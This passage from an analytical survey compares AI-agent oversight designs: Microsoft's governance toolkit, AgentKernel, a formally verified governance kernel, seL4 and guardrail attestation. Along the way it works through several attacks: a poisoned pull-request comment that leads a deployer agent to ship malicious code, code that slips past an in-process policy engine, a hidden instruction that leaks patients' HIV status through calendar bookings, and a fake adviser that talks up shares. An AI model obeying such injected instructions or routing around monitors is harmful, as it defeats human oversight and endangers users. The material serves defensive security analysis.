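Governable AI keeps the AI and its checker on separate computers. Most software agents lack this separation. The agent is a program on an ordinary server, and the checker is often a library that a developer adds to the same program. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026), works this way. AgentKernel, a design from a group at Tsinghua University, moves the checks into a separate component beneath the agent. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need their own operating system and compare their design at length with the toolkit.

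Their example is a software team with several agents. An orchestrator assigns the work, a reviewer reads pull requests (proposed code changes), and a deployer installs approved changes on the live servers. An attacker hides instructions in a comment on a pull request. The reviewer reads the comment and saves a summary that recommends the change. Later the deployer retrieves the summary, mistakes it for the team's own judgement and installs malicious code.

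### What the toolkit checks and records

The core of the toolkit is a policy engine called Agent OS, which despite its name is not an operating system. A policy is a text file of rules. Each rule names a field of the request, a comparison, a value and an action, for example:

`if tool_name equals "deploy", deny`

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, lists nine comparisons, including "greater than", "is in the list" and a match against a text pattern. A rule can allow an action, deny it, or allow it and mark it for review. The engine sorts the rules by priority and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it queries any outside policy engines the operator has connected, then falls back on a default. The default is to allow the action unless the operator changes it.

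Agent frameworks, the libraries that connect a model to its tools, have places where a developer can insert code to run before each tool call. The toolkit attaches itself there. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and usually the agent's identifier, and refuses the call if any of these is true:

1. The policy requires human approval.
2. The policy has a list of permitted tools and this one is not on it.
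3. The arguments contain a forbidden pattern.
4. The agent has used up its calls, ten by default.

An unexpected error during the check also leads to a refusal, but the draft is inconsistent about outside policy engines. In one passage, problems communicating with them count as an error that must lead to refusal. In another, the toolkit skips any engine that reports an error and, if they all do, applies the default, which may be to allow the action.

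Every decision produces a log entry with the policy, the matching rule, the action taken, the time and a snapshot of the context. Hashes link the entries, so a later change to any entry is detectable. The log records attempts but not outcomes. In an example from Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a web service reports success but returns stale data, and the log records only that the toolkit allowed the call and the agent made it.

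Each agent has a key pair for digital signatures, and other agents can challenge it to prove that it holds the private key. Each agent also has a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which starts at 500 and changes with its record of completed tasks and violations. An agent with a score below 300 can only read, or can do nothing. These measures help against an impostor, but the reviewer in the example is genuine, so its signature on the misleading summary would be valid.

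Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit governs what agents do but not what they think or say, and that it does not recognise a harmful sequence of permitted actions. If a policy permits both reading the customer database and posting to Slack, an agent can post the customer list in a public channel. Microsoft also acknowledges that the toolkit does not track the credentials an agent keeps from one task to the next. It is working on that problem separately through Dynamic Permissions, which shrink or expire as an agent's task changes or ends, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026).

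### Why a shared process leaves gaps

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. Its address space is the range of memory it can use. The processor and the operating system keep address spaces apart, so a text editor cannot normally change a browser's memory. A process also cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. It must make a request to the operating system's kernel through a system call, and the kernel can refuse. This largely meets Anderson's first two requirements for a reference monitor, because the process cannot alter the kernel and has no other way to reach files or the network.

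Two parts of the same process have no comparable separation. The policy engine and the agent's tools share one address space, where code in one part can generally read and change the data of another. Any part can also make a system call without going through the policy engine. The kernel applies one set of permissions to the whole process, and it can't distinguish a connection request that follows from an approved call from one made by code that bypassed the engine. The design can therefore guarantee that the engine checks every call it receives, but not that every action goes through the engine.

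According to Microsoft's own *Architecture*, the toolkit's enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code. The draft specification warns that a compromised agent in the same process could tamper with the information the engine uses to make its decision. For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends evaluating policies in a separate process or signing that information.

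Another gap opens when a tool starts a program. Suppose the reviewer asks to run the team's tests. The engine checks the tool's name and arguments and approves the call. The tests then run as a new process that makes its own system calls, none of which pass through the engine.

How much this matters depends on what else runs in the process. If an agent has only an email tool and a calendar tool, a hidden instruction may lead the model to request a bad email, but the model only produces text, so it cannot change the policy engine's memory. The danger is much greater when the model writes code that the same interpreter runs, or when a tool or library is itself malicious. Zou and colleagues mention smolagents, a framework for agents that act by writing code, whose documentation warns that the built-in Python executor is not a security sandbox. The reviewer is also at risk, because a pull request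 contains a stranger's code, which the tests may run.

### The case for checking inside the process

The toolkit's strength is that a team can start using it in an afternoon. Microsoft (2026) says setup takes one install command and a few lines of configuration, and a team can start with the policy engine and add agent identities later. This matters because a checker that requires changes to the server's operating system may be stronger, but it can't protect a company that doesn't install it. The toolkit supports five programming languages and works with LangChain, CrewAI and other common frameworks, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. Microsoft has also added the Agent Control Specification, a portable file that sets out where and when checks apply, whichever framework the agent uses.

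A checker inside the process also receives requests in a form that people can write rules about, such as "refund, order 1182, £900". A sandbox around the process might detect only an encrypted connection to a payment company. Checking the rules takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, by Microsoft's figures. Messages between agents on different machines take about 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of signatures and network delays.

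Many failures also involve no attack on the checker. An agent that misunderstands its task and tries to delete the production database will normally use its ordinary database tool, where a simple rule can block the deletion.

For stronger protection, Microsoft recommends running each agent, together with the toolkit, in its own container, which restricts the files and network connections available to everything inside. This limits the damage but doesn't restore complete mediation. If the deployer's container is allowed to connect to the live servers, any code inside it can use that connection, including code that bypasses the policy engine. The container can guarantee that the deployer contacts no other servers, but not that each deployment obeyed the rules.

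The engine can provide that guarantee only if it is outside the container and controls the only route to the live servers. *AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform of this kind. A separate gateway handles every external web, database and file operation, and network rules allow only the gateway to reach the outside world. AAGATE runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, so a team can separate the checker from the agent without a new operating system.

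### AgentKernel's separate kernel

Zou and colleagues treat the whole agent as untrusted, including the model and the framework around it. The agent can reach models, tools and storage only through a separate adapter for each. The Agent Kernel, a local service behind the adapters, holds the agent's private key and runs the checks. A remote registry issues and revokes agents' identities. The ordinary operating system stays in place underneath.

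The design has four parts. The identity part gives each agent a card, signed by the registry, that links its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. The agent never handles its own private key and has to ask the Agent Kernel to sign for it. An agent that creates a helper can pass on only permissions it has. When the registry revokes the parent agent's card, the helper's card becomes invalid too.

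Perception covers everything the model is about to read. The kernel labels each text by source, on a scale from the system's own instructions down to untrusted material. The text then passes through a filter for known attack phrases, a small language model that checks for manipulation attempts, and a detector for attacks spread over several conversation turns.

The third part, cognition, governs the agent's memory. One session might include a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a passage from a website (untrusted and public). A simple system would give every item remembered from the session the worst label on each scale, untrusted and secret, which would make most of the memory useless. AgentKernel works out which sources support each item, so the preference can remain trusted and public. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may write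 text that blurs the boundaries between sources, which could give an item too favourable a label.

Execution covers the agent's actions. Fixed rules check each tool call, and a language model judges ambiguous or high-impact ones. The operating system then confines the tool while it runs, and afterwards the kernel compares what happened with what the agent planned.

When several parties set permissions, the agent gets only those on which they all agree:

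S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

The three sets on the right contain the actions that the developer, the operator and the current context each permit. If the reviewer's developer permits reading, commenting and merging, the operator permits reading and commenting, and the context permits only reading, then the reviewer can only read. If a careless operator also permits deployment, the reviewer still can't deploy, because the developer's set doesn't include deployment.

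### From a permission in words to a system call

Linux handles files, connections and processes, so in AgentKernel a permission such as "may run the tests" has to be translated into those terms.

1. The test tool comes with a manifest that declares what it needs, such as reading the code, writing to a temporary folder and no network access.
2. The kernel takes the overlap between the manifest and the agent's permissions, and considers the labels on the agent's inputs.
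3. It turns the result into a list of permitted file paths, network addresses and name look-ups.
4. A privileged background program installs the list in Linux through eBPF, a facility that runs small programs inside the Linux kernel when chosen events occur, such as a process opening a file.
5. The tool starts, and the list applies to it and to every process that it starts.

If a stranger's code tries to contact an outside server during the tests, AgentKernel blocks the connection because the address is not on the list. A policy engine that had only approved "run the tests" could not stop the connection, and this is AgentKernel's clearest advantage over the toolkit on its own.

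Zou and colleagues say that no process can make a system call outside the list, but they also describe a monitor that pauses a process when it breaks the rules. This leaves unclear whether the pause comes before or after the call. If it comes after, a message containing a password may already have left the machine.

The list also controls where a tool can send data, regardless of what the data means. The deployer has to be able to connect to the live servers, and it makes much the same system calls whether it installs good code or bad. Zou and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for files, since the operating system cannot distinguish a write based on sound reasoning from one based on a poisoned memory. Whether a deployment is allowed therefore depends on the rules, the labels and the language model that judges actions.

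### The poisoned comment in both designs

| Step | Toolkit | AgentKernel |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator assigns the review | Reviewer can verify the orchestrator's identity | The same, with the developer, code and operator on the card |
| Reviewer reads the comment | Permits the read; an optional check may flag obvious instructions | Labels the comment and filters it; may still miss the attack |
| Reviewer saves the summary | Does not track where it came from | Should label it untrusted |
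| Deployer asks to deploy | Refuses if a rule forbids it or requires approval | The same, and can use the label |
| Deployment tool runs | Does not control the processes it starts | Confines it to listed files and servers |
| Afterwards | Log entry for the permitted call | Signed record, compared with the plan |

The optional check in the second row comes from a Microsoft post about the toolkit's .NET version. Microsoft shows how the toolkit can flag signs of an attack in a tool's description, such as text telling the model to ignore its instructions and send all file contents to an outside address. It also recommends validating tool results before the model sees them. But according to the list of limitations, the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in outside material corrupt an agent's reasoning. This kind of check will probably catch only crude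 attacks.

With the toolkit, the best defence is to require a person to approve each deployment, whatever led the deployer to request it. If the operator permits automatic deployment, the attack succeeds and is logged as an ordinary, authorised call.

AgentKernel can also take into account that the summary came from an untrusted source, but it is unclear how the operator should use that fact. A rule against deploying on the basis of untrusted material would also block honest contributions, because nearly every review of an outside contribution draws on an outsider's text or code. The operator would have to specify when such material becomes acceptable, and the obvious answer is after a person has approved it. AgentKernel would then rely on human approval, as the toolkit does, although it enforces approval better and can show the approver where the summary came from. Comparing the deployer's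 actions with its plan wouldn't help, since it planned to deploy and did so.

### What supports the claims for AgentKernel

Zou and colleagues call their work on AgentKernel a positioning paper, and it should be read as a design with a security argument. They report no measurements, including of how much AgentKernel slows an agent down, how many attacks it stops or how often it blocks legitimate work. They leave tests under realistic conditions and formal proofs of its security properties to future work.

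The AgentKernel paper rates AgentKernel and six other systems on capabilities taken from AgentKernel's architecture. The ratings are the authors' judgements, based on public documentation and code as of May 2026. Microsoft's toolkit gets full marks for cryptographic identity, partial marks for filtering inputs and for verifying agents from other organisations, and none for memory or execution. The comparison omits ease of installation and the number of supported frameworks, where the toolkit would do well. It also compares released software with a design that has no reported tests. Microsoft's evidence is also limited. Help Net Security reports more than 9,500 tests at launch, but these come with the project, and Microsoft cautions that results from its 30-scenario benchmark are not universal guarantees.

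The main criticism of the toolkit doesn't depend on these ratings, because Microsoft's own documents confirm that its checks run inside the agent's process. The claim that AgentKernel overcomes this problem is less well supported. Zou and colleagues say that an operator could deploy it as a separate gateway, as a process beside the agent or as a library embedded in it. If the embedded library ran the checks itself, they would share the agent's address space and face the same objection as the toolkit. Zou and colleagues reply that the agent would have no credentials or direct connections of its own, but they list this as an assumption and leave the operator to ensure it. An operator who can do so could also put the toolkit's policy engine behind a gateway and gain much of the same protection.

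### How much each design has to trust

The toolkit's rule engine is a fairly simple program that gives the same answer to the same input. But the trusted computing base for the claim "nothing goes live without approval" is far larger, because it also includes the interpreter, the agent framework and every library and tool in the process. A fault in any of them could undermine the check.

AgentKernel removes the agent's own software from this list and adds the registry, the Agent Kernel, the three adapters, the eBPF part of Linux and the cryptography. Zou and colleagues name no further additions in their security analysis. In their discussion of limitations, they add the language models that filter inputs and judge actions, and say the total is large and they have not minimised it. They assume that no attacker can compromise the Linux kernel, so in practice the whole kernel belongs on the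 list, including any code with a flaw like Copy Fail.

Adding language models conflicts with Anderson's requirement that a checker be small enough to analyse completely. The three adapters narrow the surface that an agent can attack, but they don't resolve this conflict, because everything behind them still has to work correctly.

Whether AgentKernel's two language models belong to the trusted computing base depends on the claim being made. AgentKernel combines permissions by taking their overlap, so a model fooled by an attacker may fail to remove a permission but cannot add one. The claim "the reviewer cannot connect to the live servers" therefore relies only on the signed limits, the fixed rules and the enforcement in Linux, and the models can stay outside the trusted computing base. For the claim "the deployer never acts on a poisoned summary", the trusted computing base includes the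 models and the method that traces each memory to its sources.

A kernel that interprets meaning can try to enforce guarantees that a simple one can't, but those guarantees depend on components that nobody knows how to verify. A sensible design would keep the fixed checks in a small core and let language models make its decisions stricter, never looser. Zou and colleagues lean toward this design, since their main path for actions uses fixed lists and they ask whether the model that judges actions could be removed.

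### The five questions

1. Which code is loaded? Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* describes signed releases, which let an operator check a download but tell an outsider nothing about a running server. TRACE, an extension to the toolkit, adds hardware-signed records of what an agent ran and which rules applied. AgentKernel's identity card covers the agent's code. Proof that the Agent Kernel itself is genuine, anchored in the server's hardware, is still on the authors' research agenda.
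2. Did the check run? The toolkit logs each decision, but inside the process that it governs, and Microsoft advises sending the log to separate append-only storage. Periculo, an outside red team, also identified the risk that a developer installs the toolkit and forgets to load any policies. The dashboard can then show the agent as governed while every action goes through. AgentKernel signs its records with a key that the agent cannot reach.
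3. Did every action pass through it? With the toolkit alone, nobody can promise this. With AgentKernel or a gateway the answer can be yes, provided that the operator has closed every other route to the same models, tools and data.
4. Are the rules right? Both designs leave this to people. The toolkit's strict mode, which refuses anything without an explicit permission, at least makes a forgotten rule cause a refusal. AgentKernel's signed limits contain one careless operator, but Zou and colleagues leave open who should write those limits and how anyone would check a tool's manifest against its behaviour.
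5. Is the result acceptable? Neither design tries to guarantee this. The toolkit does not check whether the content that an agent passes to a permitted tool is true, and Zou and colleagues class a poor decision that complies with the policy as a matter of reliability, outside their threat model.

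## Machine-checked proofs of a governance kernel

A checker's decision-making code can be short enough for a mathematical proof to cover everything it can do. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), McCann attempts such a proof for Mashin, a commercial system from McCann's employer for running AI workflows. A Mashin workflow mixes ordinary code with calls to language models, and a small governance kernel decides which of the workflow's actions go ahead.

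### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the theorem only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. McCann uses Rocq, formerly Coq. Rocq also lets users mark a lemma as "admitted", which means it is accepted without proof, but McCann reports no admitted lemmas. A proof about the clinic's checker can cover every possible address, while a test covers only the addresses that somebody tried.

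Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust that Rocq's kernel, which checks finished proofs, is correct and that Rocq's logic is consistent. Both risks are small. seL4 is an operating system kernel with a well-known proof of its own, and the project's *What the Proofs Assume* advises people who worry about that proof to worry about its assumptions about hardware and unverified code.

Rocq also can't check whether a definition captures what its author meant, so a person still has to read the definitions. McCann writes that if the files compile, every theorem is correct, "Not probably correct. Correct." This is true of each theorem exactly as written, but if an author defined "safe" as "has an even number of lines", Rocq would check a proof that a program is "safe" just as strictly.

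### The governance operator

A program in McCann's model can only issue directives, of which there are 14 kinds, such as calling a language model, making a web request or running a command. A handler, h, turns each directive into real input and output (I/O). The governance operator, G, wraps the handler, and the wrapped handler, G(h), processes each directive in four steps.

1. It runs four checks, which cover the program's trust level, its permissions, the phase of the workflow and any custom conditions.
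2. If all four pass, h performs the action.
3. It runs three more stages: guardrails, a record of where the result came from, and a broadcast of the event.
4. It returns the result to the program.

If one of the four checks fails, the program enters an endless loop that does nothing. The real system detects the refusal through a timeout, as McCann (2026) explains in a companion paper, *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution*.

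The guardrails run after the action. If the clinic's agent sends an email, a guardrail might withhold the result from the program, but only after the email has gone out.

The main theorem is that, for every program t, every handler h and either starting value of the flag b,

gov_safe(b, interp(G(h), t))

Here interp(G(h), t) is the program t running with G(h) handling its directives. The flag b records whether I/O is currently allowed, and gov_safe is the property that no I/O happens while the flag is false, at any point in the run, even if the run never ends. Another theorem shows that not every program has this property, because a program that performs I/O immediately with the flag false violates it.

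The theorem is attractive because it holds for any program t, including one that an attacker wrote. But it also holds whatever the checks decide, even if the operator configured them to approve every request, because it concerns complete mediation and not the quality of the rules.

### A definition that allows too much

In the definition as McCann prints it, any governance check sets the flag to true, whether the check passes or fails, and nothing sets it back to false. A program could therefore ask for permission to email a data broker, be refused, send the email anyway, send a thousand more without asking, and still satisfy gov_safe. Read literally, the theorem guarantees only that no I/O comes before the first check.

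The property in the main theorem is weak, but Mashin's operator probably satisfies a stronger one. After a refusal, its code enters the endless loop and never reaches the handler, and McCann proves separately, for a simplified version of the kernel, that a denied directive causes no I/O. However, a much worse operator could also satisfy the main theorem.

The companion paper gives a stricter definition, in which the flag is set to the result of each check and reset to false after every I/O event. This is closer to what a reader would expect, but the main theorem, as stated, can't hold for it. McCann allows a handler to perform several I/O operations for one directive, such as opening a connection and then sending a message, and the flag would already be false by the second operation. A better definition would permit all the I/O that belongs to an approved directive and no other I/O.

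### The other theorems

McCann also proves that governance holds at every level when programs supervise other programs. The proof is very short because the model gives programs at every level the same type, which McCann presents as a merit of the design. Another result is that governed programs can still compute anything an ordinary computer can, even though every action goes through a check.

The number of theorems is less informative than it looks. McCann reports 454 theorems in 36 modules, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 548 in 32, matching the figures in mashin-live's public repository. McCann counts only 30 as core results, and many of the others have one-step proofs.

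Not all of the paper's main results were checked in Rocq. McCann argues, without a machine-checked proof, that no computable function could replace the language model in a workflow. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But it does not follow that no program has the property. McCann also accepts that language models are computable functions, which contradicts the conclusion as stated. The argument would not have passed a proof assistant without a justification for the missing step.

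### From the proof to the running kernel

In a process called extraction, Rocq can translate functions from a proof into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. Mashin's developers compile the extracted code into a library, and a bridge written in C connects it to BEAM, the virtual machine that runs Mashin. Over 50 runs, McCann measured a median of 0.23 milliseconds for a governed action and 0.24 for an ungoverned one, so governance adds no noticeable delay.

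The extracted functions decide whether a program's trust level and capabilities permit a given directive. McCann's list of these functions does not include the operator G. The proved code can therefore decide whether a program may make a web request, but unproved code in the runtime has to call it before every action and enforce the result.

Nobody has verified the C bridge either. If the library is unavailable, the runtime falls back on an unproved version written in Elixir, the language of the rest of the system. The fallback keeps workflows running after a fault, but an attacker who can stop the library from loading will face only the unproved version. An operator who cares more about the guarantee than about keeping workflows running would want the system to refuse all actions instead.

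In the model, programs can act only through directives, and the theorem does not apply to real programs that lack this restriction. McCann writes that Mashin used to enforce the restriction by convention. In related work, he replaces the convention with compilation to WebAssembly, whose programs can reach the outside world only through functions the host provides. Without a barrier like this, a program could open a connection by itself, as code running beside Microsoft's policy engine can.

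### What 70,000 tests can show

To connect the model with the runtime, McCann rewrote the Rocq specification as a 148-line reference interpreter in Elixir. A test program generated random directives, trust levels and sets of permissions, and compared the interpreter's decisions with the runtime's. It tested seven properties with 10,000 inputs each. Another 36 conformance tests each correspond to one Rocq theorem.

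The 188th random input revealed a bug. The specification allowed a program with the trust level "tested" to run a command, but the runtime blocked it because two of its parts used different names for the same permission. Unit tests had missed the bug, which is good evidence for the method, although this bug happened to be a safe one because it made the runtime too strict. After the repair, McCann found no disagreements in more than 70,000 inputs. He is inconsistent about what the tests covered. When describing the method, he says they compare the reference interpreter with the BEAM runtime, but in his list of limitations he says they do not test the runtime directly.

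Suppose the two versions disagree on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n independent inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

For 70,000 inputs, the bound is about one in 23,000. But only one of the seven properties directly compares every decision to allow or deny, and that property was tested on only 10,000 inputs, so the bound for wrong decisions is about one in 3,300. A system that handles a million actions a day could therefore make about 300 wrong decisions a day even after a perfect test result.

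Even this bound applies only to inputs that resemble the random ones. Random testing gives no bound for inputs that an adversary chooses. If a fault appears only when a request contains one particular 64-bit number, 70,000 random numbers have about a 4 in 10¹⁵ chance of finding it, but an attacker who knows the number will trigger it on the first attempt.

A function this small can be tested on every possible input. The model has 14 kinds of directive, six trust levels and eight capabilities, each of which a program either has or lacks. That makes 14 × 6 × 2⁸ = 21,504 cases, which a computer can test in moments. The companion paper reports a comparison of this kind between the extracted library and the Elixir version, covering all combinations of trust and capability. This is stronger evidence than the random tests, and it meets Anderson's demand for a checker small enough to test completely.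 The function is this small because it ignores the content of a request. It can decide whether a program may make web requests, but not which address the program may contact or how much money it may send.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof of its code

McCann claims the same standard of evidence as seL4, but seL4's developers went considerably further. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that isolates the programs running on it from one another. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. It first proves that a detailed executable specification conforms to an abstract one, then that the C code conforms to the executable one. This proof covers every input, including any that an attacker picks, while Mashin's tests compare only a sample of decisions.

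The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines for each verified line of code. It took about 20 person-years, including developing new tools, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Ordinary use and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects before the C verification began in earnest, and the verification found 144 more. Many of these were typing mistakes, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

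Updating a proof after the code changes also takes a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year. A governance kernel should therefore keep its rules in a separate data file, as Governable AI does, so that a new spending limit doesn't require a new proof.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes later proofs that the kernel enforces access control and can prevent information from flowing between isolated programs. Other proofs show that the compiled program matches the C code, so users of the verified configurations no longer have to trust the compiler. By then the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

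Several assumptions remain. The developers still assume that:

- the hardware works as their model predicts and nobody has tampered with it;
- about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, along with the management of caches;
- about 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly;
- devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

The proof that secrets do not leak also excludes timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

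The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. In that time, its developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. This record is self-reported but plausible, and it suggests that users of a verified system should look for problems in the parts the proof does not cover. The specification is one of those parts. Klein and colleagues accept that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect.

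### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfectly implemented checker can enforce only certain kinds of policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that track a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has information only about what the program has done so far, not about what it will do next or would have done with different data.

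Schneider proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, policies of the form "this never happens". Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs. Γ is a safety property if every run σ outside it has some step i such that

no continuation of σ[..i] belongs to Γ

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. In other words, every violation becomes irreparable at a definite step, and the monitor can stop the program just before it.

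"Never pay more than £500" is such a policy, because nothing the agent does after a payment of £501 can undo the violation. A daily limit also qualifies if the monitor keeps a running total. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. A similar rule would stop an agent from reading the customer database and then posting to Slack, a sequence that Microsoft's toolkit does not recognise. But "sending" must include every way of getting a message out, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hard to find.

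"Eventually finish the task" is not a safety property. However long an agent has been idle, it may still finish, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Schneider describes a monitor that, once a seller has taken a payment, blocks every action except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing.

A deadline such as "finish within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a violation is definite once the time is up. But a monitor can't enforce it, because the time will run out even if the monitor stops the agent. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's theory to cover such cases by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

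Secrets can leak through actions that are each permitted. Suppose the clinic's agent books follow-up appointments in a calendar that outsiders can see, and a hidden instruction leads it to give patients with HIV morning slots and everyone else afternoon slots. Every booking is permitted, but anyone who knows the code can tell from the calendar who has HIV. To detect the leak, the monitor would have to compare a booking with the one the agent would have made for a different patient, which it never observes.

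The monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead, for example by assigning slots in order of request. This closes the channel but also prevents the agent from giving a patient a convenient time. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks everything enforces every safety property. Similarly, a program that loops forever without acting satisfies McCann's gov_safe.

### Monitors that edit, and proofs about all runs

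*More Enforceable Security Policies* later analysed monitors that can also insert actions of their own and suppress a program's actions without stopping it. Such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as the policy that every payment must have a receipt. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot make it issue a receipt after paying. A monitor that can insert and suppress actions can hold back the payment until the agent issues the receipt and then release both, or it can issue the receipt itself.

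This works because the missing action is simple. The monitor couldn't finish a research report that an agent abandoned halfway unless it were as capable as the agent, and a monitor that capable would be far too complex to verify.

Schneider's limit applies to monitoring. He excludes theorem provers from it because they analyse all of a program's possible runs in advance. The information-flow proof for seL4, for example, establishes a kind of secrecy, apart from timing, that no monitor could enforce exactly. But that proof relied on the complete code of a small kernel and a precise specification. Nobody has a comparable specification for a large language model, or a workable method for proving that a model meets one, so monitoring is usually the only option left for the agent itself.

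### The five questions

1. Which code is loaded? A proof applies to particular source code and has no bearing on what a distant server is running. Remote attestation could confirm that the server loaded the compiled library. With Mashin, an outsider would also need to know whether that library or the Elixir fallback made the decision.
2. Did the check run? McCann proves that the model's log has an entry for every event, and that changing an event while keeping its stored hash is detectable. An operator who also recalculates all the later hashes would produce a consistent false log, so an outsider needs an independent copy of the latest hash.
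3. Did every action pass through it? In the model this is true by construction, because programs can only issue directives. In the running system it depends on the barrier around the programs, on the runtime's unproved code and on BEAM.
4. Are the rules right? The main theorem holds for any rules, including one that approves everything. Proof can still help with particular rules. McCann proves, for example, that untrusted code cannot make web requests and that a higher trust level never removes a permission. People have to decide whether these are the rules they want.
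5. Is the result acceptable? McCann excludes this explicitly, since the proofs do not cover whether a model's output is harmful, biased or false. A program can pass every check and send a doctor the wrong diagnosis.

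## Proof-of-Guardrail: showing a user that a safety filter ran

A machine-checked proof is little use to someone chatting with an AI agent on Telegram, because they cannot see which program the developer is running. The developer may advertise a safety filter and never switch it on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to prove to a user that a particular guardrail ran before a particular reply went out.

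Several of the researchers behind Proof-of-Guardrail work at Sahara AI, a company that develops tools for agents. Sahara AI's web page about the project, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, illustrates the problem with an invented investment adviser, ALICE Finance Copilot. The adviser's developer advertises fact-checked answers but has disabled the fact-checker. Hidden instructions direct the agent to promote shares in the developer's company, with exaggerated projections if necessary. The agent tells a customer who asks about the shares that they will rise tenfold within a year.

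A developer could prove that the filter ran by publishing the whole agent, but even an honest developer, like the grant agency in the first section, may have good reason to keep it private. Jin and colleagues also rule out an independent auditor, because these agents work across many platforms and no single auditor is trusted by all their users.

### A public filter around a private agent

The design puts the guardrail and the code around it in a public wrapper program, which anyone can read, and keeps the agent private.

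1. The developer loads the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings, into a TEE.
2. The TEE platform hashes the wrapper. The result is the measurement, m.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent as a secret input. The agent is not part of m.
4. A user sends a message, x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs, and produces a reply, r.
5. The wrapper computes a second hash, d, and asks the platform to sign a document that contains both m and d.
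6. The user receives the reply and the signed document.

The second hash covers the message and the reply together:

d = Hash(x, r)

The platform signs any d that the wrapper submits and has no information about whether the guardrail ran. The user has to infer whether it did from the public code. If the code identified by m can compute d only after the guardrail has processed the reply, a signed document containing both m and d is evidence that this guardrail processed this reply.

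Jin and colleagues built the system on Nitro Enclaves, the TEE of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, Amazon's hypervisor generates the signed document, so the user has to trust Amazon. But the machine is in Amazon's building, out of the developer's reach. The user is therefore better off than the hospital in the first section, whose clinic might keep the server in its own back room.

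### What the user checks

The user, or a program acting for the user, verifies the signature up to Amazon's root certificate and then checks the measurement, as in any remote attestation. This design adds a third check, that the hash of the message and the reply matches d.

The checks take about 5 milliseconds and work offline. The measurement is the hardest to check properly, because the user needs a reliable source for the expected value. Sahara AI suggests computing it from an image that the developer releases, or rebuilding the image from the source code. A user who only copies the number from the developer's website confirms only that the developer runs what it published, which could be a wrapper with no guardrail. Rebuilding the image is better but can be difficult. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of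 Bits, reports that fully reproducible images remained a challenge for a similar system at Meta.

What the user verifies also depends on which of a Nitro enclave's several measurements they compare. One covers the whole image file, another the Linux kernel and start-up files, and a third the application. Sahara AI's instructions use the third, which leaves the kernel unchecked, so a careful user would also compare the measurement of the whole image. An enclave in debug mode reports only zeros, so it will fail either comparison.

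### One proof for one question

The demonstration that Jin and colleagues released on Telegram leaves the user's message out of the hash, so d covers only the reply. They allow this when the reply doesn't need to be tied to a message, but it weakens the proof considerably. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the guardrail would block the agent's careless "Yes". A dishonest developer could ask the agent whether Paris is in France, obtain an attested "Yes", and show that to the user. With the full formula, the third check would fail because the hash would cover the question about Paris. Short answers are the easiest to misuse this way, since a long answer usually makes clear what question it addresses.

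The full formula still doesn't show when the exchange took place. A genuine reply about a share price could be hours old. The signed document includes a time, and AWS says the signing certificate expires three hours after issue, so a user can reject old documents. The document can also include a nonce from the user. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system originally included neither a time nor a random value from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its attestation report indefinitely. Meta now ties each report to a single connection.

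The demonstration also relies on the language model to copy its own reply. The model first writes the text to be attested, as an argument to a tool call, and then writes the message that the user reads, but nothing forces the two to match. In Jin and colleagues' sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. Both texts begin with "No", but the visible reply continues "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the attested text continues "Do not put the whole". The agent's message still describes the attested text as the exact response.

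The difference may be an editing error, and both texts give the same advice. But if the conversation ran as printed, the third check would fail for the reply shown in the chat. A user following Sahara AI's instructions would miss this, because the instructions have the user hash the copy that comes with the document. To catch it, the user would also need to compare that copy with the reply in the chat. A sounder implementation would have the wrapper hash the outgoing message itself, as the general protocol describes.

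### The tests on Amazon's servers

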